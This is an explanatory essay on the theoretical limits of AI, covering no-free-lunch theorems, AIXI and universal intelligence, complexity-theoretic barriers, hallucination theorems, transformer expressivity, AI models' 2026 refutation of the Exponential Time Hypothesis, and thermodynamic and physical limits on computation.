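A well-known theorem appears to rule out a learner this general. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen, averaged equally over every possible problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each day whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 ways to predict each day from the days before. Each way is right every day in one sequence, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three and wrong every day in the last, so its average error rate over the eight sequences is one half.

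This result depends entirely on the equal weights. If all eight histories are equally likely, the first two mornings carry no information about the third, so there is nothing to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that on this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one.

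If the two simplest histories, always tasty and never tasty, each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each, a learner that expects each day to be like the one before is now wrong 39% of the time, and one that expects the opposite is wrong 61% of the time. Solomonoff's weights likewise give extra probability to every computable pattern. The advantage can be small, though. Lattimore and Hutter call their own proof of a free lunch extremely weak, and they doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training examples.

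Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that a preference for short programs is just another assumption about the world, and therefore consistent with the theorem. This is correct, but equal weights are also an assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified them. The evidence favours simplicity, since *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that almost all possible sequences are incompressible, yet such data are extremely uncommon in practice. The theorem therefore gives officials no reason to expect that AI systems must stay narrow.

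A weaker claim holds without any weights: no single algorithm succeeds wherever some algorithm could. For any prediction program, a programmer can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the symbol to which the first assigns the lower probability. The first program then gets every symbol wrong, while a learner that happened to start with the second program would get every symbol right. Solomonoff's learner would learn to predict this output, because the second program is only slightly longer than the first. The same construction can't be used against Solomonoff's learner, because no program can carry out Solomonoff induction.

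### From predicting to acting

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI gives every computable environment it might be in an initial weight of 2^−K, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It considers every possible future, weighs each by its current probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when the information seems likely to increase its later reward.

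Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a measure. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. The sum runs over all computable environments. A chess computer like IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else. AIXI gets the highest score possible, by construction.

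This makes AIXI an upper bound only in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. Suppose an agent picks one of two doors, once, in each of two environments. In the first, which takes 5 bits to describe, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives nothing. In the second, which takes 7 bits, the rewards are swapped. Going left adds 1/32 to the score and going right adds 1/128, so AIXI would go left if nothing else mattered. An agent that always goes right would beat it in the second environment. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. In one of their examples, a player wins $10 for every "yes" until the thirteenth round, when "yes" gets the player shot. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer in that round, even though a player not intelligent enough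 to notice the pattern might have survived.

The average also obscures most of what worries regulators. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301, so an agent could go from failing completely at a task of that complexity, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer network, to doing it perfectly with no visible change in its score. The ceiling on Υ therefore puts no useful limit on any specific dangerous ability. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weighting itself, rejecting Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a basis for the measure.

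### No machine can run it

Finding the shortest program for a hypothesis requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. So nobody can compute K, AIXI's actions or an agent's score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define random sequences as those with no pattern, although no set of tests could check for every pattern.

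AIXI's score is an upper bound even if nobody can reach it, but the bound might be very loose. It is tight in one respect, because Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent in their proof looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table and ignores the rest. With only two possible observations and 100 steps, the table would need about 10^30 entries, and nobody could work out what they should be. Chung and colleagues, by contrast, could write down their code and test it.

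Real learners can only approximate the ideal, and Li and Teng show that an approximation that is good on average can still be terrible in particular situations. Suppose the ideal learner gives some opening passage a probability of one in a million. An approximate learner could make 1,000 coin-toss predictions after that passage, and its average total loss would rise by at most 0.001 bits. But in a world where the passage always occurs, those 1,000 predictions are worthless. More generally, the extra error averaged over all worlds stays in proportion to the average shortfall, but in a particular world it can grow in proportion to that shortfall divided by the world's starting weight. Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models with strong benchmark results can fail badly in unusual situations.

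### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or technically on the *universal machine* that runs it. This choice matters little for prediction. If a translator between two languages takes 500 bits, a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits in one language needs at most 1,500 bits in the other, and the limit on total squared prediction error rises from 347 to at most 520.

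An agent that acts has no such protection. In a language that gave the second pair of doors the shorter description, AIXI would go right and have no chance to correct the mistake. Leike and Hutter construct a much worse case. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, they design a language that gives a high starting weight to one extra environment. This environment looks just like the ordinary world until the agent departs from that behaviour, after which it never gives any reward. AIXI never departs, so it never finds out that it isn't in this environment. If the chosen behaviour predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

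The rigged language need not be very strange. If the agent obeys only while it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, any program from the original language can run in the rigged one with about 10 extra bits. Leike and Hutter also show that for almost any agent, including one that does nothing, there is a language in which it gets close to the top score. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

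Nobody has found a fully satisfactory fix. A 2010 attempt to single out a natural universal machine failed. Requiring the machine to have a short translator to some reference language still leaves someone to choose that language. Making the agent explore more frees it from its starting weights in the long run, but it then has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The objection does little to weaken Solomonoff's result about prediction, but it undermines the use of Υ to rank real agents, because the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

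### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable, but AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or another agent like it. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover a world with two AIXIs.

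The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if an adversary picks the actions, such an agent can fail to learn even an environment that copies its last action back to it. A standard rescaling of the probabilities prevents this failure in environments without randomness.

A more successful repair relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use it in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to build agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. These agents can predict one another consistently, and they behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical agents each get 3 points if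 both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Under classical game theory, both defect and get 1. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so both cooperate and get 3. When the world contains other agents, the best achievable result depends on how the agents reason about each other. This approach still assumes unlimited computing power.

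### From AIXI to today's models

In June 2026 a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, which the group has since revised. They treat AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence and place superintelligence below it, describing superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually everything. They use AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence, alongside extrapolation from current trends and a separate list of physical limits. They also acknowledge that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

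Genewein and colleagues then ask whether current methods could lead towards that endpoint. A model that reaches the minimum cross-entropy loss on sequences from many sources will predict like a Bayesian learner that weighs up those sources. With a broad enough range of sources, this approaches Solomonoff induction. Other results suggest that a good enough predictor can do most of what AIXI does, with little need for a separate planner. Kim (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that an agent can get arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run by predicting its rewards directly. Like most practical reinforcement learning, this method doesn't use a model of the environment. Genewein and colleagues conclude that developers might take the current approach as far as superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers".

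They call this argument "neither complete nor conclusive". It assumes a large enough model and a training method that finds the minimum, and today's models still struggle to keep learning after training, handle very long tasks and plan reliably. Known algorithms that approximate AIXI by brute force need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step in intelligence. A larger gap is that AIXI's definition puts no limit on computation. The theory can therefore show that a certain level of intelligence is possible in principle, but not whether reaching it would take ten times today's computing power or more than the planet could supply.

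## Do proofs that a problem is hard, or that a design is limited, cap what AI can do?

AIXI's definition leaves out the amount of computation needed to solve a problem. Computational complexity theory studies how fast that amount grows with the problem's size, whatever program is used.

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether a panel of on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 2 off, or switch 5 on", and a setting obeys the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. Engineers can translate many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, into this form.

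A computer can easily check a proposed setting by going down the list, but finding one that works seems much harder. A panel of 100 switches has 2^100 settings, or about 10^30. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that reduces the search to roughly 8 × 10^20 steps, but each extra switch still multiplies the work by about 1.6.

The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and that a computer can translate any other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore show that P and NP are the same. Most researchers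 believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the most difficult input of each size. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP), but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Their instance was not a worst case, and a delivery company would settle for a route 1% longer than the best. The claim in a Fortune article on AI's limits (2023) that a few hundred points would take years on a supercomputer is therefore wrong.

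NP-hardness also applies to people. The essayist Gwern quotes an argument that AI will not suddenly become godlike, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. That growth is a reason to expect diminishing returns from extra computing power, but it doesn't show that human abilities are near the limit.

### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claimed that no feasible amount of computation could produce human-like behaviour by learning from data. They imagined an engineer who can draw unlimited examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a set length, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. They argued that even this task is intractable, because a fast method for it would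 also quickly solve a problem that other researchers had proved NP-hard.

In that problem, a solver receives examples with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program beats chance, given a promise that one of the two is true. Anyone with a fast learning method could solve it by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. The learning method would therefore provide a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible.

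Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objected that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It treats examples from the NP-hard problem as if they were human behaviour, so the learner must cope with every possible source of examples, including ones that amount to secret codes. Human behaviour is one particular source, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. The same argument would imply that no machine can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but machines do this well.

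Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the assumptions built into particular learning systems, which make some patterns easier for them to learn than others. Both seem a long way off. The objection leaves open whether human behaviour is easy to learn, which is a question for experiment.

### Why models make things up

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that every language model hallucinates on some possible set of questions. The proof lists all the models that a training method could produce and all the questions anyone could ask. It then defines the right answer to question 100 as something that none of the first 100 models would say, and does the same for every other question. Each model therefore gets infinitely many questions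 wrong.

The proof takes the construction that defeats any single prediction program and applies it to a list of them. It doesn't depend on any conjecture, but its "right answers" are chosen only to contradict the models, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or history. It also counts every answer except the right one as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a hallucination rate using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. If 20% of the observations in a large sample are of things that appear in it only once, the chance that the next observation will be something new is also about 20%. Varshney gives the same method as an example of how to assign a probability to something that has never happened.

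Suppose a model trains on statements of people's birthdays. If the model is *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies, it has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that were not in its training data. It cannot infer which of these are true, because no pattern connects a name to a date, so nearly all of the ones it produces will be false. The model therefore makes up about a fifth of the birthdays it states.

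The theorem applies to a model that always produces a statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". They attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can gain points but never lose them. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points, so a guess gains points on average only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

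Abstaining removes the false statements without supplying the missing facts, which the model would still have to look up.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a performer swaps pairs of cups n times. To find the ball, a person would follow the swaps one after another. In a transformer that has to answer immediately, each layer instead processes the whole list of swaps at once, and the number of layers stays the same however long the list is.

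Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem. They assumed that the number of digits in each number inside the network grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Under that assumption, a transformer that answers in one pass can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can, if each component of the circuit takes a kind of vote among its inputs. Most researchers believe that such circuits cannot track five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps, but this is another conjecture. If it is true, any given transformer will fail once the list is long enough, and adding layers will only increase the length at which it fails.

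The limit disappears if the model can write out its work. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so a model that notes the ball's position after every swap has to deal with only one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. For models that write out their work, as current reasoning models do, the single-pass theorem mostly affects how many steps they need and doesn't cap what they can do. Tracking a thousand swaps, for example, may take a thousand written steps.

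### Varshney's conjecture

Varshney suspects that plain transformers lack something more basic, the ability to take tasks and ideas apart and recombine the pieces into new ones. Shannon's theorem sets a statistical limit, but physics also has algebraic limits, such as the theorem that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Varshney conjectures that intelligence has an algebraic limit too. On this view, general intelligence requires the ability to recombine, which the network of the human brain supports and the plain transformer does not.

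The conjecture would explain why AI models do very well at some tasks and badly at others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, and Varshney argues that the ability to decompose and recompose ideas produces this pattern. Varshney wants researchers to pursue other designs, including information lattice learning, which Varshney helped develop. It breaks knowledge into simpler parts by moving down a hierarchy and recombines them by moving back up.

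The mathematical results AI produced in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of this idea. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. Scientific American reports that the AI used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

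Experts' comments on two other results suggest how the models work. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says the tools were familiar but apparently had not been applied to this problem in this way before. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. Another OpenAI proof concerned how quickly the chance of winning falls when players play many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* says the proof started where Yuen's 2016 paper had left off and went beyond the limits of that paper's strategy. A month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT 5.5 on the problem without much success.

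Adapting a method from one field to a problem in another looks very much like decomposing and recomposing ideas. Either the models have this ability or research mathematics requires less of it than the conjecture suggests. Varshney could reply that the conjecture concerns plain transformers, whereas these models write long chains of reasoning and have had a great deal of training beyond predicting text. That would save the conjecture, but the conjecture would no longer limit the systems developers build. Varshney could also point to AI's failures. In June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which AI has made no progress. The conjecture will be hard to test until someone names a task that a system without this ability must fail.

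### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI models overturned the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a standard assumption about hardness in complexity theory. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it in 1999. Researchers had been finding faster methods for 3-SAT, but all of them took about 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables (the switches in the example) and c is a constant. For the 1985 method, c is about 0.69. ETH held that c could not keep falling towards zero. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, there is some c above zero for which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in 2^(cn) steps, even allowing for an extra polynomial factor.

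The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH but would still be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm on large inputs. Computer scientists write 2^o(n) for running times like this one, where the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

An internal research model at Anthropic found a 2^o(n) algorithm on October 16. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input. An internal model at OpenAI found one independently, in a manuscript dated October 17, and the company announced it on October 26. Anthropic's paper came out within a day. Both algorithms do more than 3-SAT requires, because they count how many settings obey all the rules. They take

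2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Since √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every node connects to every other and each connection carries a string of bits. Each node has a table of numbers, and the answer is a sum, over all possible strings, of products of the tables' entries. Computing this sum directly would take exponential time, so the algorithm rewrites the condition that two connected nodes agree on their shared string as a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative. It then merges groups of nodes term by term and repeats the process on the merged network.

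Each level of this process divides the exponent by √2 but squares the number of nodes the network needs. Halving the exponent takes two levels, so a network of 1,000 nodes would have to grow to 10^12. Squaring the number of nodes doubles its logarithm, which is why the running time contains the square root of the logarithm.

Both companies also had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper, with log log n squared, which is still enough to refute ETH. Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, so people have to. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found it correct.

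OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand the proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Others soon simplified the argument, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler proof that appeared about a month after the announcements.

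### An algorithm that nobody can use

If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 970,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every setting. The new algorithms would overtake the 1985 method only at about 2^86 variables. The real constants are far larger. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, a number far greater than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. A second version in the same paper does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the rules in the example).

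Majdoddin, working with Claude models, lowered the estimated size at which Anthropic's method would beat the best existing algorithms on general 3-SAT problems from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Majdoddin also calculated that no algorithm built on the same plan could help below about 2^6000 variables, however much its constants improved. The refutation therefore changed what researchers know about how difficulty grows as problems get larger, but it made no existing problem easier to solve and broke no encryption. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) uses the episode to argue that complexity theory long ago lost sight of what an efficient algorithm means in practice.

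### Results that lost their premise

Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, had proved that if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve a particular problem faster than some stated limit. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow runs with Bill Gasarch, gives examples. One concerned finding a *clique*, a group of k people who all know each other, in a network of n people. If ETH held, the exponent of n in the running time had to grow in proportion to k.

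Those proofs contained no mistakes, but they no longer establish anything about the problems themselves. Many can be rebuilt on a weaker assumption, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99), and the new algorithms are consistent with it because they are slower than that on large enough inputs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the old bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. In the table, ε is any positive number, however small.

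| Problem | Ruled out if ETH were true | Ruled out if the 1990 hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Shortest route through n points on a plane | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Clique with one member from each row of a k × k grid | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

In other cases the conclusion itself turned out to be false. *Cluster Editing* asks whether k changes, each adding or removing one link, can turn a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Cao and Chen had conjectured that some algorithm could do this in time 2^o(k), apart from a polynomial factor. Others then proved that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true. After ETH was disproved, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gave one. This took new work, because a faster method for 3-SAT carries over to another problem only if translating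 that problem into 3-SAT doesn't make it much larger. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems for which no speedup has been found so far, most of which require the parts of the solution to be connected to each other.

The press has sometimes left out the assumptions behind these results. In 2015 two MIT researchers showed that, if a stronger version of ETH is true, the standard way to count the edits needed to turn one string of text into another is essentially the best possible. The Boston Globe's headline was "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist". The World Economic Forum's *What are the limits of computer science?* (2015) did mention the unproven assumption. That assumption is now known to be false, but the result can probably be rebuilt on a related hypothesis about rules of unlimited length, which Brunner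 and colleagues say is still open. Nobody has found a much faster method or proved from an established premise that none exists.

A bound that rests on a conjecture is only as certain as the conjecture. ETH had stood for 27 years, but its wide use in other proofs was never evidence that it was true. Van Rooij's argument would need an unproved assumption even if Guerzhoy's objection failed. The claim that a one-pass transformer cannot follow the cups also needs one. Those assumptions were not refuted in October 2026, and most experts still accept them, but proving them means ruling out every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has imagined. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected a published proof that P ≠ NP because the proof made an unwarranted assumption about what all algorithms must do. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see people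 or machines prove whether P equals NP.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Proving that no algorithm can solve a problem is sometimes easy, as a commenter on Computational Complexity (2026) pointed out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. The first program would be wrong about the second, so the first program cannot exist.

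This *halting problem* also limits people, because a person who follows a fixed method is carrying out a program. Both people and machines can tell that many particular programs will stop. The problem becomes decidable when memory is limited, as a comment on *Paradigms for computation* notes. A program with a kilobyte of memory has about 2^8000 possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. Nobody could wait that long, so the practical obstacle is again the amount of computation.

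Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. It says that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a machine could list, some true statement about numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds must therefore surpass machines, because a person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But a person can see this only by trusting that the axioms are consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove. A machine can also derive that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent. It can add their consistency as a new axiom, as a mathematician might, but the enlarged set will then have an unprovable statement of its own.

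## What do thermodynamics and physics allow?

Turing's and Gödel's theorems hold for an ideal computer with unlimited time, memory and power. Physics limits how little energy a real computer can use, how fast it can run and how much it can store. Since 2016, several researchers have also applied the equations of thermodynamics to learning, sometimes with an "entropy" that has nothing to do with heat. Such a result is only an analogy until someone ties it to a quantity an engineer could measure.

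### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Imagine a box that holds a single gas molecule and stores one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. One way is to remove the partition between the halves and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where V is its volume, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume slowly halves gives

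W = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K (27 °C), that heat is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The same minimum holds for transistors and magnets because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a physical entropy of k ln 2, and erasing it reduces that entropy to zero. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

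D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, applied this to one of the simplest learning algorithms, which fits a straight line through the origin to a set of points. The computer reads the points, outputs one number for the slope, and clears the points from its memory. Its minimum energy is

E = kT ln 2 × [H(data) − H(slope)]

where H is the entropy in bits. A million points, each stored as two 16-bit numbers, contain at most 32 million bits, so the minimum is at most about 9 × 10^-14 joules. The calculation takes about four million operations, and a chip that performs 10^12 operations per joule would use more than 40 million times the minimum.

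D'Ambrosia and colleagues found that the minimum depends mainly on the number of data points. It is lower when the data are less noisy, because one coordinate then nearly determines the other, so each point has less entropy. The minimum rises with the entropy of the data that the computer discards and falls with the entropy of the slope, which is what the computer has learned. If the computer kept its data, the minimum would be zero.

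### A large training run

A training run of 10^27 operations, on hardware that performs 10^12 operations per joule, uses 10^15 joules, or about 280 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Spread over 100 days, that is a steady 116 megawatts.

Landauer's minimum for the same run depends on how many bits each operation erases, which depends on the chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, and some of those serve other purposes, so 10,000 erased bits per operation is a reasonable round figure. The run would then erase 10^31 bits, which would take at least 2.9 × 10^10 joules, or about 8 megawatt-hours. That is 1/35,000 of the 280 GWh, and less than a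 typical American household uses in a year.

The 8 MWh minimum applies only to computers that erase bits. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, erases nothing, because its output reveals its input. An AND gate loses information, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, and a 0 does not reveal which pair went in. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can avoid this loss. The computer keeps a record of every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs all its steps backwards, which returns the record to its blank starting state. This leaves the input and the answer without erasing anything.

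Reversible computing of this kind needs extra memory and steps. It saves energy only if the hardware can recover the energy stored in each component, and the losses approach zero only as the steps become extremely slow. Ho and colleagues explain that a conventional transistor discharges quickly and loses most of its stored energy as heat, and that engineers would have to redesign it substantially to avoid this. These obstacles are practical, and no law of physics sets a minimum of 8 MWh or any other minimum proportional to the number of operations.

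### Limits on speed and storage

In 1962 Hans Bremermann argued that no computer of mass m can process more than mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, Bremermann's limit is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the subject, notes that physicists have largely disputed his derivation.

The modern version rests on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system whose average energy is E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a completely distinguishable state. If each operation requires such a change, then in a time t

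number of operations ≤ 4Et/h

*On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* recounts how Seth Lloyd applied the theorem in 2000 to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that devotes the energy of its entire mass to computing. By the formula, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second and complete the 10^27-operation training run in about 2 × 10^-24 seconds. Light travels less than the width of a proton in that time, so no part of the laptop could use another part's results.

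How closely a machine can approach the limit depends on which energy one counts. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers already reach it if E includes only the energy of the interactions that operate their logic gates. Nearly all the energy in Lloyd's calculation is in the mass of atoms, which an ordinary chip does not use.

The step from physical changes to operations is also open to challenge. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Stephen Jordan (2017) describes quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. The theorem sets a minimum time for reaching a completely distinguishable state, which need not be the time one step of a computation takes. Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density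 of information and a maximum speed for signals.

Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on information density in 1981 from the physics of black holes. A sphere of radius R that contains a total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each needs 1.6 × 10^13.

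A government cannot use limits this far from anything in use to predict which AI systems to expect. Genewein and colleagues list them, along with the speed of light, among the constraints on a superintelligence, but add that such limits do not easily show whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. They also list a constraint that probably matters much sooner, which is that an experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's biological processes, unless someone can simulate the organism accurately enough.

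### How efficient conventional chips can become

Ho and colleagues looked for a ceiling closer to existing hardware. They considered only CMOS, the technology behind almost all of today's processors, and asked how many operations such a chip could ever perform per joule. They used 4-bit operations, which need less energy than the 16-bit kind and still suffice for some AI work. Two costs dominate, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

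energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

A transistor needs far more energy than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 to hold a bit reliably, because at that energy random thermal motion would keep flipping the bit. Ho and colleagues allowed between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times the limit. They assumed each operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The figure of 30 comes from a circuit of about 300 transistors that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, with a tenth of them switching at a time.

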